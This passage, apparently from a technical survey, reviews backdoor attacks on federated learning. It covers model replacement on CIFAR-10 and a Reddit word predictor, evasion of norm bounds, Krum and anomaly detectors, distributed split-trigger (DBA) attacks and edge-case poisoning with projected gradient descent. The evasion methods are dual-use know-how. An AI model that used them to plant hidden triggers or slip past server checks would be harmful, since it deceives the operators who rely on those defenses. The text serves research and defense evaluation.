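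The attacker also uses a lower learning rate than honest clients, so that X stays near the global model and later training is less likely to erase the backdoor. As a side effect, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops after the attack and then rises again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think that most models near X lack the backdoor, so the first honest updates move the global model out of the small region where the backdoor works. Since the attack has already moved the model in the backdoor's direction, further training often leads it back to one with the backdoor. A higher learning rate avoids the drop but may produce a more conspicuous update.

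### Results on CIFAR-10 and Reddit

For the image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a ResNet18 network with 2.7 million weights and the 100 clients described earlier. CIFAR-10 contains few of the cars that the attacker wanted the model to label as birds: 30 green ones, 21 with racing stripes and 12 in front of striped walls. For each backdoor, the attacker trained on all but three of the matching images, mixed with 640 ordinary ones. It made six passes at an initial learning rate of 0.05, while honest clients made two at 0.1.

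In the single-shot test, one attacker took part in one round. Backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined over the next 95 rounds, while accuracy on ordinary images did not drop. In the repeated test, an attacker controlling one client (1% of the total) matched a data poisoner controlling twenty (20%), even though the server selects any given client only about once in ten rounds.

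The attack also worked with a pixel pattern as the trigger, but the attacker then needed 20,000 ordinary images, or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With fewer, the attacker's model overfitted and labeled most images as birds. A client with a typical share of the data would have about 500 images, so the semantic backdoors are better evidence of what a single compromised client can do.

The text experiments used one month of Reddit posts and treated each of 83,293 users as a client. The server picked 100 of them per round to train a next-word predictor with 10 million weights. The attacker chose a trigger sentence and its last word, then replaced the ends of ordinary text sequences with that sentence. The attacker computed the loss only on the last word, which left the rest of the model's behavior nearly unchanged.

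Again, a single submission brought backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, and unlike with the image backdoors, accuracy did not dip afterwards. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, make up 94% of this model's weights, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. Honest clients therefore seldom change the weights behind a rare trigger sentence. Backdoors with a common trigger sentence or an unusual last word faded sooner, but even a poor one, "like driving" followed by "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds.

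In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors soon disappeared if they were planted at the very start, when honest updates are large and mostly similar. Those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once, each with at least 90% accuracy immediately afterwards. This required a longer update and lowered accuracy on the main task by less than 1%.

In the paper's best-known comparison, model replacement needs eight compromised participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy on word prediction, whereas data poisoning needs 400. The detailed results match the figure for model replacement, since 0.01% of the clients were enough, but they put data poisoning at 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,080. Data poisoning therefore needs either 50 or about 250 times as many compromised participants as model replacement.

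The 50% is an average over 100 rounds. If the server picked clients at random, it would select one of the eight clients, out of 83,293, only about once in 104 rounds, and there would be a 38% chance that it selected none of them in 100 rounds. The result therefore depends on the backdoor lasting after one submission, and on when that submission happens.

### Tests against anomaly detectors

Although secure aggregation hides individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested several defenses that inspect them, in case a future protocol allowed it.

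If the server rejects updates that exceed a length bound, the attacker can split its update among several clients and scale each part to the bound. An attacker with five of the 100 clients in a round reached 50% backdoor accuracy on word prediction with updates of ordinary length. If the server keeps the bound secret, the attacker can find it by submitting longer and longer updates from one client until the server bans that client. It can also estimate the bound by training a few models on difficult text and measuring how long honest updates get. A bound estimated this way would exclude only the longest 5% of the honest updates.

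The attacker can shorten its update further by choosing its backdoor sentence carefully. At a scaling factor of 80, "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update of length 53.3. With "amazing" as the last word, the length fell to 37.3, and with the rarer "palatable" it rose to 89.5. Keeping "delicious" but changing "is" to "tastes" reduced the length from 53.3 to 26.7. A sentence with an unusual beginning and a popular last word is easiest to plant, since the model has less to unlearn.

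The server could not detect the attacker by comparing the angles between clients' updates, because honest updates were almost at right angles to one another and the malicious update was also almost at right angles to them. Comparing each submitted model with the global model worked better, since scaling made the attacker's model stand out. The attacker reduced this difference by using 1 − cos(X, G) as the anomaly term in the constrained loss, which kept its model closer in angle to the global model and gave higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale. AlignIns also uses the global model as a reference, but it measures the angle of the update rather than of the submitted model, and scaling does not change that angle.

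A server could also test each submitted model and reject those with poor accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this failed because models from honest clients often had poor accuracy too. When training ran for 100 rounds without an attack, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model that was no better than guessing.

### Krum and median aggregation

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" argues that Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbors, makes the attack easier. Because the server no longer averages updates, the attacker has no reason to scale and instead submits a backdoored model close to the global one from every client it controls. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, honest updates were so scattered that a tiny fraction of attackers had a high probability of getting the backdoored model selected. The paper predicts that Multi-Krum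 would be similarly vulnerable but reports no separate test of it.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, supply one. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and put three attackers into each round. Their version of Constrain-and-Scale limits both the length and the direction of the update. They compared it with a plain scaled backdoor:

| Aggregation | Plain scaling: ASR | Plain scaling: clean accuracy | Constrain-and-Scale: ASR | Constrain-and-Scale: clean accuracy |
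|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 98.52% | 92.17% | 100% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 7.91% | 84.00% | 75.99% | 71.31% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.35% | 94.44% | 99.54% | 92.99% |

Scaling alone is enough against plain averaging but nearly useless against either form of Krum, which discards distant updates. Adding the constraint makes the attack work against both forms. Under Krum, though, clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower than with scaling alone, and a server might notice that. Subramanian and colleagues were promoting their own attack and had no incentive to make constrain-and-scale look good, so its success under Multi-Krum is fairly convincing. But attackers made up 30% of every round, far more than in the 2018 experiments.

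Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that taking medians instead of averages blocks model replacement. They object that median aggregation makes the model less accurate even without an attack, reducing the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

### Clipping and noise on Reddit

They raised the same objection to clipping with added noise. The server picked 1,000 clients per round and told all of them the clipping bound, so the attacker could use train-and-scale to stay just within it. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in the round. Some backdoor sentences worked much better than others, and five of the ten could not be planted within a bound of 15. With noise of 0.1, backdoor accuracy was still 25%. Tighter bounds and stronger noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

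### The reply on EMNIST

A year later, Sun and colleagues at Google and Cornell viewed clipping more favorably. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits sorted by writer, with 3,383 clients holding about 100 images each. The server picked 30 clients per round to train a small convolutional network. The attacker collected 7s written by certain people, in most tests about 300 images from 30 writers, and tried to make the model read them as 1s.

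The attacker stayed within the clipping bound by training with projected gradient descent, which pulls the model back within the permitted distance during training. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor, and weak noise helped the defense at a bound of 5. The attacker took part in every round of these tests, which corresponds to controlling 3.3% of all clients.

The attack became harder as the number of writers increased from 10 to 50. With more writers, the model has more handwriting styles to learn, and the honest clients' correctly labeled examples counteract the attack.

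In both papers, a tight enough bound stops the attack. They disagree about whether the server can set such a bound without limiting honest clients, which depends on how long honest updates are compared with the update the attacker needs. On EMNIST, most honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 left them unchanged. On Reddit, the bounds that stopped the attacker also limited what honest clients could contribute.

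The attackers' tasks differed too. Few Reddit users write about pasta from Astoria, so little in the honest data contradicts that backdoor, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately gave honest clients data that contradicted the backdoor they tested. The papers also judge success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, because a security hole is dangerous even if it is later closed. Sun and colleagues tracked the backdoor's accuracy throughout training, so an occasional success counts for less.

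### Later tests of norm bounds

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by varying both the target and the number of malicious rounds. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with one attacker among the 30 or 40 clients in a round. Without a bound, a single scaled submission planted the backdoor. With bounds of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10, a single submission failed under all three bound-aware attacks they tried.

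An attacker who took part in every round also failed against a suitable bound if the target was a common kind of image, which in these experiments included green cars. If the target was rare in honest clients' data, the model gradually learned the backdoor, reaching 50% accuracy on it after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. So clipping reliably removes the advantage of scaling, but an attacker who can take part in many rounds may not need it.

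Lycklama and colleagues also addressed the harm a tight bound can do to the main task. They set the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, so that it shrinks as training converges, and found no slowdown on the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had ruled out a median-based bound because it hurt accuracy too much. The multiplier of 1.5 may explain part of the difference, since a bound at the median shortens half the updates. But Lycklama and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't show whether their bound avoids the loss of accuracy on word prediction.

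They also built a working version of the proofs that clipping requires under secure aggregation. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, are more pessimistic about clipping. With one malicious client out of 20 on CIFAR-10, they reached an attack success rate of 90.49% and a clean accuracy of 87.93%. They assume an attacker who sees all honest updates before sending its own, but this attack does not use them. The attacker scales its update to the clipping bound, as in train-and-scale. They report that one such client was enough for the attack to succeed at every bound that still let the model learn properly.

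One client in 20 is 5% of the federation, twice the attacker's share in Lycklama and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rounds. They consider persistent attacks unlikely on phones, because an attacker would need more than 1% of the clients to be selected often enough, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. A small federation lacks this protection because a single client can be more than 1% of it.

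## DBA: splitting the trigger among several attackers

An attacker who controls several clients can train all of them on the same trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed giving each client a different part of the trigger instead. In this distributed backdoor attack (DBA), no client trains on the whole trigger, yet the global model responds to the whole more strongly than to any part. They reported that DBA succeeds more often, lasts longer and evades defenses better than a single attacker with the full trigger. Researchers often test new defenses against it.

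The comparison behind these claims is flawed because DBA used three or four attackers and the rival attack used only one. Lian and colleagues reran it with equal numbers of attackers and found that most of DBA's advantage came from the extra attackers.

### How the attackers divide the trigger

On images, the whole trigger is four white bars in two rows of two, near the top-left corner. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each bar is one pixel high and four pixels wide, so the trigger covers 16 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the bars are six pixels wide. Each of the four attackers paints its own bar on some of its images and changes their labels to the target, which is the digit 2 on MNIST and "bird" on CIFAR-10. The attacker then trains on a mixture of these images and correctly labeled ones. To test the global model, Xie and colleagues paint all four bars on an image at once.

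Attacker i looks for the weights that maximize

Σ P[G(R(x, φ_i)) = τ] + Σ P[G(x) = y]

The left-hand sum runs over the attacker's poisoned examples and the right-hand sum over its clean ones. G is the next global model, R(x, φ_i) is the input x with part i of the trigger added, τ is the target label and y is the correct label. An attacker with the full trigger maximizes the same expression with the whole pattern φ in place of φ_i. DBA attackers must agree in advance on the target label and on who uses which part, but they train separately and don't need to see one another's updates.

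Besides bars, Xie and colleagues used pieces of a four-letter logo and of a picture of a pair of glasses. They also tested the attack on loan records, which they divided among 51 participants by US state. Three attackers each altered two of six features, setting them slightly above the highest values in the data.

### Repeated and single-shot tests

In the repeated test, every attacker takes part in every round. The server averages ten clients per round. On the image datasets, four of them are attackers under DBA, compared with one in the single-attacker version. The attack begins only after the global model has converged, because earlier poisoning kept the model from learning its main task. DBA had a higher ASR than the single attacker on all four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the loan records and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of images.

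In the single-shot test, each attacker submits one update, scaled up for model replacement. On images the scaling factor γ was 100, which exactly offset the server's averaging and its learning rate of 0.1. The paper gives γ as the learning rate divided by the number of clients, but 100 fits only the inverse. On MNIST, the DBA attackers submitted their updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker submitted its update in round 18, so both attacks finished together.

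Both attacks had a high ASR at that point, but the single attacker's backdoor faded much faster. After 50 more rounds, DBA's ASR on MNIST was 89% and the single attacker's was 21%.

Xie and colleagues tried to compare DBA fairly with a single attacker by matching the total number of trigger pixels. In each training batch of 64 MNIST images, an attacker poisons 20. The single attacker paints 16 pixels on each of its 20 images, while each of the four DBA attackers paints 4 pixels on each of its own 20, so both attacks use 320 pixels. But the DBA attackers together train on 80 mislabeled images instead of 20, and the server receives four malicious updates instead of one. Either difference could explain the result even if splitting the trigger had no benefit.

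### Gap, location, scaling and timing

Xie and colleagues varied the design of DBA one factor at a time, mostly in the single-shot test.

The gap is the distance between the bars. With no gap, the attack still worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the backdoor faded sooner. With the bars in the four corners of the image, the ASR was low on all three image datasets, both right after the attack and later. Xie and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks, which process an image in small regions, could not recognize four distant bars as one trigger. They recommended a gap greater than zero.

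The DBA paper also tested the whole trigger at positions from the top-left corner through the center to the bottom-right corner. On MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, it worked worst near the center, which usually contains the object the model has to recognize. Honest clients keep training the model on those pixels and so overwrite the backdoor. For MNIST, the paper reports 1.45% in the center and 91.57% in the top-left corner 40 rounds after the attack. It calls these figures main-task accuracy, but they are presumably attack success rates (ASR), since the passage is about how fast the backdoor fades. The loan records showed a similar pattern. A trigger made of features that matter little for the prediction still had an ASR of 85.72% after 20 rounds, while one made of important features had an ASR of zero.

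A larger scaling factor γ makes the backdoor last longer but reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a γ of 40 was enough for an ASR above 90% right after the attack, and higher values mainly made the backdoor last longer. On Tiny-ImageNet, a γ of 110 reduced clean accuracy to 2.75% in the round of the attack. Clean accuracy normally recovers after a few rounds, but a server that tests the model would detect the drop.

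Scaling also makes the timing important. When all the attackers submitted their scaled updates in the same round, the attack performed poorly on every dataset. Each update is large enough to replace the global model alone, so several together push the model too far and ruin its accuracy. If the attackers wait too long between submissions, the model may forget the early parts of the trigger before the last one arrives. An intermediate interval worked best on MNIST and the loan records, while on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet any interval from one to 50 rounds worked about equally well.

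### The original tests against defenses

Xie and colleagues tested the repeated attack against RFA and FoolsGold. Under RFA, which replaces the average with a geometric median, the single attacker failed on Tiny-ImageNet for at least 80 rounds, while DBA succeeded. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DBA reached a much higher ASR, and did so faster. On the loan records, both attacks worked, but the single attacker needed over 20 more rounds.

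Their explanation was that a client that trains on a smaller trigger changes its model less, so its update should lie closer to the median and receive more weight. The measured distances on MNIST were 1.03 to 1.48 for the DBA attackers and 2.57 for the single attacker. On CIFAR-10 the difference was proportionally smaller, at 148 to 175 for the DBA attackers and 196 for the single attacker.

DBA's advantage comes from the number of attackers as well as from these distances. RFA weights each update by the inverse of its distance, so a rough calculation from the average distances on CIFAR-10 gives the four DBA attackers together 4.7 times the weight of the single attacker. They would have four times its weight even at the same distance, so nearly all of the difference comes from their number. On MNIST the same calculation gives a factor of 8.4, so distance may explain more of the difference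 there. But the number of attackers also affects the distances, since four malicious clients out of ten can pull the median toward them more than one can.

DBA's advantage over the single attacker looks even more striking under FoolsGold. On MNIST, DBA had an ASR of 91.55% in round 30, while the single attacker had 2.91%. FoolsGold is supposed to reduce the weight of clients that resemble one another, but it gave the four DBA attackers weights of 0.99 to 1.00 each, or 3.98 in total, and the single attacker 1.00. It thus hardly restricted either attack, and DBA had about four times the weight because it had four times as many clients. Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to this larger total. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold reduced the weights of most DBA attackers, but their total of 1.82 still exceeded the single attacker's 0.79.

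Under Multi-Krum, with 12 clients per round on the image datasets, DBA did better than the single attacker on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Both attacks did poorly on MNIST and the loan records. Again, DBA's four attackers have an advantage unrelated to splitting the trigger. With 12 clients and f = 4, Multi-Krum scores each update by its distances to its six nearest neighbors. Up to three of a DBA attacker's neighbors can be its accomplices, whereas a lone attacker has none.

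### Doubts about the comparison

Xie and colleagues were aware of the problem and ran another test in which the single attacker also submitted several updates. To keep the number of poisoned examples equal, they first reduced the share of poisoned examples in each of its batches, to a quarter in the image tests. DBA then did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they instead gave the single attacker a quarter of its dataset for each submission, DBA's backdoor lasted longer on all three image datasets. They did not consider the first version entirely fair, because one client could attack several times while each DBA client attacked once. These mixed results already made it doubtful in 2020 that splitting itself helps.

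*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) raises another objection, calling the forced selection in the repeated test unrealistic. In its own test with random selection, DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet even under plain averaging, while the rival attack that the paper promotes succeeded. Dao and colleagues also used random selection when they benchmarked DBA.

Lian and colleagues looked for later work that separated the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers. None of the 19 attack studies they reviewed compared a split trigger with the full trigger used by the same attackers. They also examined 15 papers, 11 on defenses and four on attacks, that use DBA as a benchmark. Four of these don't report how many clients carried out DBA, and eight don't say whether the server selected those clients at random. One paper included a full-trigger attack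 with the same number of attackers by design, and three others happened to include one, but none of the four presented it as a comparison with DBA. Lian and colleagues chose the 15 papers deliberately, so the counts may not represent all papers that use DBA.

### Separating the split from the number of attackers

To separate the two effects, Lian and colleagues ran three main versions of the attack, which they call arms. The table gives each arm's resources as a fraction of arm B's.

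| Arm | Attackers | Trigger on each poisoned image | Malicious updates | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | whole | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 4 | whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | one part | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Xie and colleagues compared arm A with arm C, which have the same number of trigger pixels but differ in everything else. Arm B divides that comparison into two steps. The difference between A and B is the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between B and C is the effect of splitting the trigger among the same attackers.

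The experiments comprised 875 training runs. In the main runs, 100 clients held uneven shares of the data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5) and the server picked ten per round. The attackers did not scale their updates. With random selection, the attack lasted 200 rounds, and four attackers submitted 80 updates in total on average. With forced selection, it lasted 20 rounds, and four attackers submitted exactly 80. Another 100 rounds with only honest clients followed. All three arms used the same clients, data and sequence of selections, so each run in one arm has an exact counterpart in the others.

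The next table shows the average ASR over five random seeds, with random selection, no defense and the bars close together as in the original DBA.

| Data and network | A, end of attack | B, end of attack | C, end of attack | A, 100 rounds later | B, 100 rounds later | C, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
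| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 18.4% | 67.3% | 29.0% |

On ResNet-18, four attackers with the full trigger (arm B) do slightly better than arm C at the end of the attack and clearly better after 100 honest rounds. Without arm B, the results would seem to confirm the claims for DBA, since C is ahead of A by 34.9 points at the end of the attack and by 26.4 after the honest rounds.

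Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers increased the ASR for every seed in every setting where they measured the effect. The average gain per setting ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gains came from a test with 14 attackers, while the largest with four attackers was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit attacks were tuned equally well.

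The result for the convolutional network on MNIST depended on tuning. C was 56 points behind B at the end of the attack because Lian and colleagues had tuned the number of training passes for B. Two passes were enough to plant the full trigger but often failed to plant the parts. With six passes, C was 1.7 points ahead of B at the end of the attack and 8.7 points ahead after 100 honest rounds, though the later result varied greatly from seed to seed.

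B's images carry four times as many trigger pixels as C's, which could give B an unfair advantage. Lian and colleagues therefore also ran B with a quarter of the poisoned images, making the total numbers of trigger pixels nearly equal. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, C was then 5.8 points ahead at the end of the attack but 1.5 points behind after 100 honest rounds. Splitting the trigger gave no lasting advantage in this comparison either.

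Lian and colleagues also recreated the single-shot test on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, DBA kept 8.5 points more than a single attacker who submitted once, which reproduces the reported advantage. But four attackers with the full trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker. A single attacker who submitted four times came within 6.1 points of those four and also beat DBA. This is strong evidence that the number of submissions was decisive on CIFAR-10. However, they used different learning rates from the original and did not repeat the test on MNIST, where the well-known figures of 89% and 21% come from.

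Their evidence has other limits. All the triggers were patches in images, and the server used FedAvg except in the tests of defenses. With five seeds, even a result in the same direction for every seed has a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.0625, so they report ranges instead of claiming statistical significance. They designed 365 of the 875 runs after seeing the main results, including the single-shot test and all the tests of other layouts. The paper is a recent preprint. The effect of adding attackers is so large and consistent that these limits cast little doubt on it, but they matter more for the smaller effects of splitting.

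### What the model learns from the parts

The name "distributed backdoor" suggests that the server assembles a trigger from parts that are harmless alone. Xie and colleagues gave this impression with heat maps of the image regions that influence the model's prediction. An MNIST model classified an image of a 4 correctly when the image carried any one of the trigger's four bars, but classified it as a 2 when the image carried all four.

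Lian and colleagues tested every combination of bars on every model and found that a single bar often works well. The best single bar reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR after split training, but only 19% after training on the full trigger. In 19 of the 60 models from arm C, one bar was enough for an ASR of at least 80%. No model in any arm needed all four bars, defined as an ASR of at least 80% for the whole trigger and at most 20% for every incomplete one.

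The training objective makes this result likely. Each DBA attacker trains its model to give the target label whenever its own bar appears, and nothing in its data teaches the model to require the other three. The heat maps may show a different result because they come from round 16 of an attack that started in round 10, and the model may not yet have learned to respond to single bars by then.

It also suggests why the full trigger works better than its parts, even though no client trained on the full trigger. If each part pushes the prediction toward the target, several parts together should push harder. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) describes the same pattern for models that classify graphs and suggests that federated training may memorize the combined effect of the parts. On Lian and colleagues' image models, though, the full trigger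 added a median of only 13.2 points to the ASR of the best single part, so the combined effect may be small.

A low ASR for the full trigger may therefore not be enough to show that a defense works. A server might remove the model's response to the whole pattern while one bar can still trigger the backdoor. None of the 15 papers that used DBA as a benchmark tested for this.

Attackers can also use overlapping parts of the trigger. When each client trained on two neighboring bars instead of one, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 kept 10 to 14 points more after 100 honest rounds. It then lasted about as long as with the full trigger, with half the trigger pixels.

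### Split and full triggers under the same defenses

Xie and colleagues had also claimed that DBA is harder to detect. Lian and colleagues tested this by running arms B and C against four defenses, with random selection and the bars close together. The results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 were:

| Defense | ASR, full trigger (B) | ASR, split trigger (C) | Malicious updates admitted, B | Malicious updates admitted, C |
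|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

Without a defense, the two arms had almost the same ASR, at 87.0% and 86.4%. Under every defense, the split trigger did worse than the full one. The three defenses that can exclude updates also accepted a smaller share of arm C's malicious updates, so splitting the trigger did not disguise them. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the ASR below 3% for both arms.

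These results are consistent with the success Xie and colleagues had against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. They put four attackers in every round, whereas random selection from 100 clients leaves about two-thirds of rounds without any attacker. They also compared DBA against a single attacker, not four. An attacker who can get four clients into the same round may well get past Multi-Krum, but Lian and colleagues' results give no reason to think that splitting the trigger would help.

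The CIFAR-10 figures come from a rerun with corrected code. Lian and colleagues' original code applied the defenses to the weights and also to the running statistics of batch normalization, a layer that rescales values inside the network. This crashed every run with FLAME on ResNet-18 and distorted other runs. After the correction, FLTrust accepted about 60% of the malicious updates instead of about 26%. Results for these defenses can therefore depend heavily on an implementation detail that many papers don't report.

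### The disagreement over the corners

The two papers' findings differ most clearly on where to put the parts of the trigger. Xie and colleagues found the four corners a poor choice, while Lian and colleagues found that splitting helps most there.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 100 honest rounds after the attack, the split trigger's ASR was 9.6 points lower than the full trigger's when the bars were close together. It was 3.8 points higher with the bars eight pixels apart and 16.6 points higher with the bars in the corners. Moving the bars from close together to the corners raised the full trigger's ASR by only 2.3 points but the split trigger's by 28.5 points. With the bars in the corners, the split trigger's ASR was also higher for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 (by 10.0 points), for a grayscale version of CIFAR-10 (18.5 points) and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs (2.6 points). In all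 four corner-layout comparisons, the split trigger had the higher ASR for every seed.

The two groups disagree partly because they judge success by different comparisons. Xie and colleagues compared DBA in the corners with DBA at smaller gaps and saw a low ASR in the corners. Lian and colleagues mainly compared split and full triggers in the same layout. A split trigger could do badly in the corners and still beat a full trigger there. But this cannot explain the results on CIFAR-10, where moving the bars to the corners also made the split trigger much stronger.

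The attacks themselves were different too:

| | Xie and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | one scaled update per attacker | unscaled updates over 200 rounds |
| Selection | fixed rounds | random |
| Honest learning rate on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Full trigger in the corners for comparison | no | yes |

In the single-shot test, the attackers plant each part of the trigger only once, and the next scaled update may partly overwrite it. Over 200 rounds, they can keep reinforcing all four parts. This might explain why distant parts failed in one design and worked in the other, but Lian and colleagues ran their single-shot test only with the bars close together. Repeating it with the bars in the corners would be the most direct way to test this explanation.

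The results on MNIST agree more closely. Lian and colleagues also found that splitting the trigger works badly in the corners, with C about 63 points behind B at the end of the attack. However, they used only two training passes, which had already put the split trigger at a disadvantage in the original layout, and did not try more.

It is also unclear why the corners help on the other datasets. Xie and colleagues' explanation for why the corners failed assumes that the model has to recognize the four bars as one pattern, but a model that responds to single bars doesn't need to. Moving the bars to the corners puts them farther apart and also places them at the edges of the image, far from the object. Lian and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

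The layout also affected how well the backdoor survived a repair of the finished model. In Neural Cleanse, the server reconstructs a likely trigger from the model and then retrains the model to ignore it. With the bars close together on ResNet-18, this reduced the ASR to 20.9% for the full trigger and 11.7% for the split one. With the bars in the corners, the ASR after the repair was still 35.4% for the full trigger and 58.4% for the split one, and clean accuracy fell by about six points. The repair never removed the full trigger while leaving a single bar working. Lian and colleagues did not test the corner layout against Multi-Krum, FLAME or FLTrust, so the split trigger's low success rates under those defenses apply only to bars placed close together.

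## Edge-case attacks: poisoning inputs that honest clients rarely hold

An edge-case attack teaches the model to mislabel natural but rare inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes. Unlike DBA, it doesn't require anyone to add a trigger pattern to the input. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in response to Sun and colleagues, in whose experiments honest clients had weakened the backdoor with correctly labeled examples of the targeted inputs. If hardly any honest client holds such examples, few honest updates counteract the backdoor, and it can build up slowly even if the server limits the size of every update.

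Bagdasaryan and colleagues' semantic backdoors were similar, and a NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked what was new. The main difference is where the attacker finds inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used features that occur in CIFAR-10 itself, such as green cars and racing stripes, while Wang and colleagues went outside the dataset for images that a good model should classify easily but has probably never seen.

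### What counts as an edge case

Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs. A set of labeled examples D_edge is a p-edge-case set if

P(x) ≤ p for every (x, y) in D_edge

where p is a small positive number. The label y can be anything the attacker likes. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur in the ordinary distribution are easier to detect than rare ones.

Nobody knows P for real images, so the attacker has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues run ordinary images through a trained network, record the outputs of its second-to-last layer and fit a mixture of Gaussians to them, with one Gaussian per class. A candidate image is an edge case if it has a low density under this mixture. The 7s from ARDIS, a collection of digits that priests wrote in various handwriting styles in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, had a much lower density than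 the digits in the standard MNIST test set.

The same reviewer found the definition loose, because almost any images from outside MNIST would also score low. The definition also gives no value for p. In practice, the attack depends less on this formula than on whether honest clients hold correctly labeled examples of the targeted inputs.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues collected 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labeled them as trucks. For handwritten digits, they labeled Swedish 7s as 1s. They also built edge-case sets from photographs of people in traditional Cretan dress, positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens.

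The Southwest test set contains only 196 images, made from 49 photographs in four rotations each. Most of the CIFAR-10 success rates in the later papers below are multiples of 1/196, so they were probably measured on the same images. On this set, a difference of two percentage points between defenses is only about four images, which could all be rotations of one photograph.

### Three versions of the attack

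The versions differ in how much of the client the attacker controls.

In the data-only attack, which Wang and colleagues call "black-box", the attacker mixes edge-case examples with ordinary ones so that the model learns the backdoor without forgetting its main task. The resulting update may have an unusually large norm, which the attacker can reduce only by changing the data.

In the projected attack, the attacker also controls the training and keeps the local model within a chosen distance δ of the global model. The method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Sun and colleagues had used for their norm-bounded attack in 2019. It works as follows:

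1. The attacker starts from the global model G and trains for one or more steps on the mixed data, which gives a model L.
2. It measures the distance ‖L − G‖.
3. If the distance is at most δ, it leaves L alone. Otherwise, it replaces L by G + δ · (L − G)/‖L − G‖, the nearest point within the permitted distance.
4. It continues training from there and repeats the check.

Suppose G is (1, 1), δ is 2 and training has moved the model to (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker shrinks it to (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and continues training from (2.2, 2.6). Because training continues after the projection, the attacker can keep looking for a model that has the backdoor and lies within δ of G. If the server clipped the finished update instead, it would shorten the update in the same way, but no further training would follow.

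The third version combines projection with the scaling used in model replacement. The attacker projects to the server's bound divided by the scaling factor, as in Sun and colleagues' attack, so the scaled update stays within the bound.

With ten equally weighted clients and a bound of 2, the attacker could project its model to within a distance of 2 of the global model and submit the update unscaled, or project to within 0.2 and multiply the update by ten. Either way, its update moves the global model by at most 0.2. Without scaling, the global model moves only a tenth of the way to the model the attacker trained, and the backdoor may not work there. With scaling, the global model ends up close to the attacker's model, provided the other updates roughly cancel, but the attacker has to find a backdoored model within a much smaller distance.

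### What the theorems claim

Wang and colleagues also offer three theoretical results, which they take as evidence that backdoors are hard to prevent and to detect.

The first connects backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies them. Suppose that a change smaller than ε is enough to make the model give the attacker's label to each edge-case input. Then, under certain conditions, an attacker can get the same result by leaving the inputs alone and changing the weights W of a single layer to W′, where

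‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √|D_edge| / ρ

Here |D_edge| is the number of edge-case examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the activation matrix, which lists the layer's input for every example. If ε is 0.1, there are 100 edge-case examples and ρ is 2, the change is at most 0.5 in size.

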